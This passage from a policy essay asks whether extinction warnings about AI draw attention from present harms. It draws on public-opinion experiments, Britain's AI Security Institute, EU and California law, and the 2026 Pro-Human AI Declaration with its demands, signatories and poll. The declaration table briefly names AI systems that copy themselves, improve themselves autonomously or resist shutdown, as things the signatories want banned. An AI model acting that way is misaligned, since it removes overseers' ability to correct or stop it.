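The divide can also do harm by limiting whom politicians consult. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields study opaque models, unreliable tests and weak governance, often without learning from each other. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a field's boundaries also affect whom politicians treat as experts. They would define AI safety as any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy, and would bring both kinds of researcher into political discussions. If politicians invite only people who study catastrophe to a hearing on AI safety, nobody there will speak for the job applicant whom software marked down. That would support the complaint Nature's editors made in 2023, even if public concern about her case never fell.

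### Legislators and funders

Hoes and Gilardi questioned members of the public in their experiments, and the other studies counted papers and their authors, so none of this research shows how legislators or funders divide their time and money. Testing the distraction argument properly would require comparing hearings, staff posts and grants on each subject before and after a surge of extinction warnings, and estimating what would have happened without the warnings. For example, a donor who fears extinction might otherwise have given the same money to malaria research rather than to a union of content moderators.

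The evidence from individual cases is mixed. Phillips cites Britain's AI Security Institute as a body that takes severe risks seriously, and notes that it has moved away from ethical concerns. Supporters of the distraction argument could cite the same change as evidence. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But the stated priorities were national security and crime, so the change is better evidence that security concerns displaced ethical ones than that fear of extinction did.

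The European Union's rules on the largest models took effect before its rules on hiring software. That order would be expected if warnings of extinction drew attention away from present harms, but legislators blamed late technical standards for the delay to the hiring rules. California, by contrast, passed a law on catastrophic risks in 2025 and several laws on AI at work in 2026.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

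Joint campaigns are another test of whether warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms, because groups competing for attention should find it hard to make demands together. In March 2026, many from both groups made joint demands in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Its 33 principles range from broad values to specific demands for regulation, and the table lists the main demands.

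| Subject | What the signatories want |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
| Other powerful systems | Off-switches, independent review before development if control is in doubt, and no systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown |
| Companies' power | No monopolies, bailouts, exemptions from oversight or undue influence over the rules |
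| Claims about products | Accurate statements of what systems can and cannot do |
| Chatbots and children | Tests before release for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts, and no exploitation of children's emotional attachment |
| Synthetic media | Labels on anything people could mistake for human work |
| Personal data | Rights to see, correct and delete it, including from training data |
| Liability | Responsibility for defects and inadequate safety controls, with criminal penalties for some executives |
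| Professional advice | The same duties as human professionals in fields such as health and law, including a duty of care and disclosure of conflicts of interest |

The union signatories were the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and SAG-AFTRA. The rights, consumer and democracy groups that signed included Public Citizen, Common Cause, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, Tech Equity and Protect Democracy. FLI, ControlAI, PauseAI, Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI signed from the existential-risk side, and Malo Bourgon of MIRI signed as an individual. Religious conservatives also signed, including the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

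AI Now, DAIR, Amnesty International and European Digital Rights were still not on the list in May 2026, though an organisation may stay off it for many reasons.

The declaration's demand for accurate claims about products and its principle against undue influence each address one of Gebru's main complaints. It covers the harms that labour and human-rights critics have documented much less thoroughly. None of the 33 principles mentions discrimination, collective bargaining, facial recognition by police, payment for creative work, the people who label data, or the pay and health care of workers such as the Kenyan moderator. The closest it comes to a labour demand is that large-scale changes to work should have democratic support.

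The coalition's own poll of 1,004 likely US voters fits the experimental results. In it, 73% wanted children protected from manipulative AI, 72% thought companies should be legally responsible for harms, and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until it is proven safe. Like Hoes and Gilardi's participants, the voters did not have to choose between priorities.

Extinction risk and present harms compete more for money than for support in a poll. Hardin reported that FLI would spend up to $8 million on an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, aimed at Americans who already feel AI's effects. Announcing the declaration, FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre, spoke first of systems that had "harmed children and ruined lives". An organisation best known for warning about extinction was therefore paying to draw attention to present harms, though more to those affecting children and families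 than to those affecting data workers.

Cooperation on particular laws would be stronger evidence than a shared declaration, because lobbying takes staff time that a group could spend elsewhere. There are few examples, though FLI signed the unions' letter to Congress and Californian unions supported a bill on frontier models.
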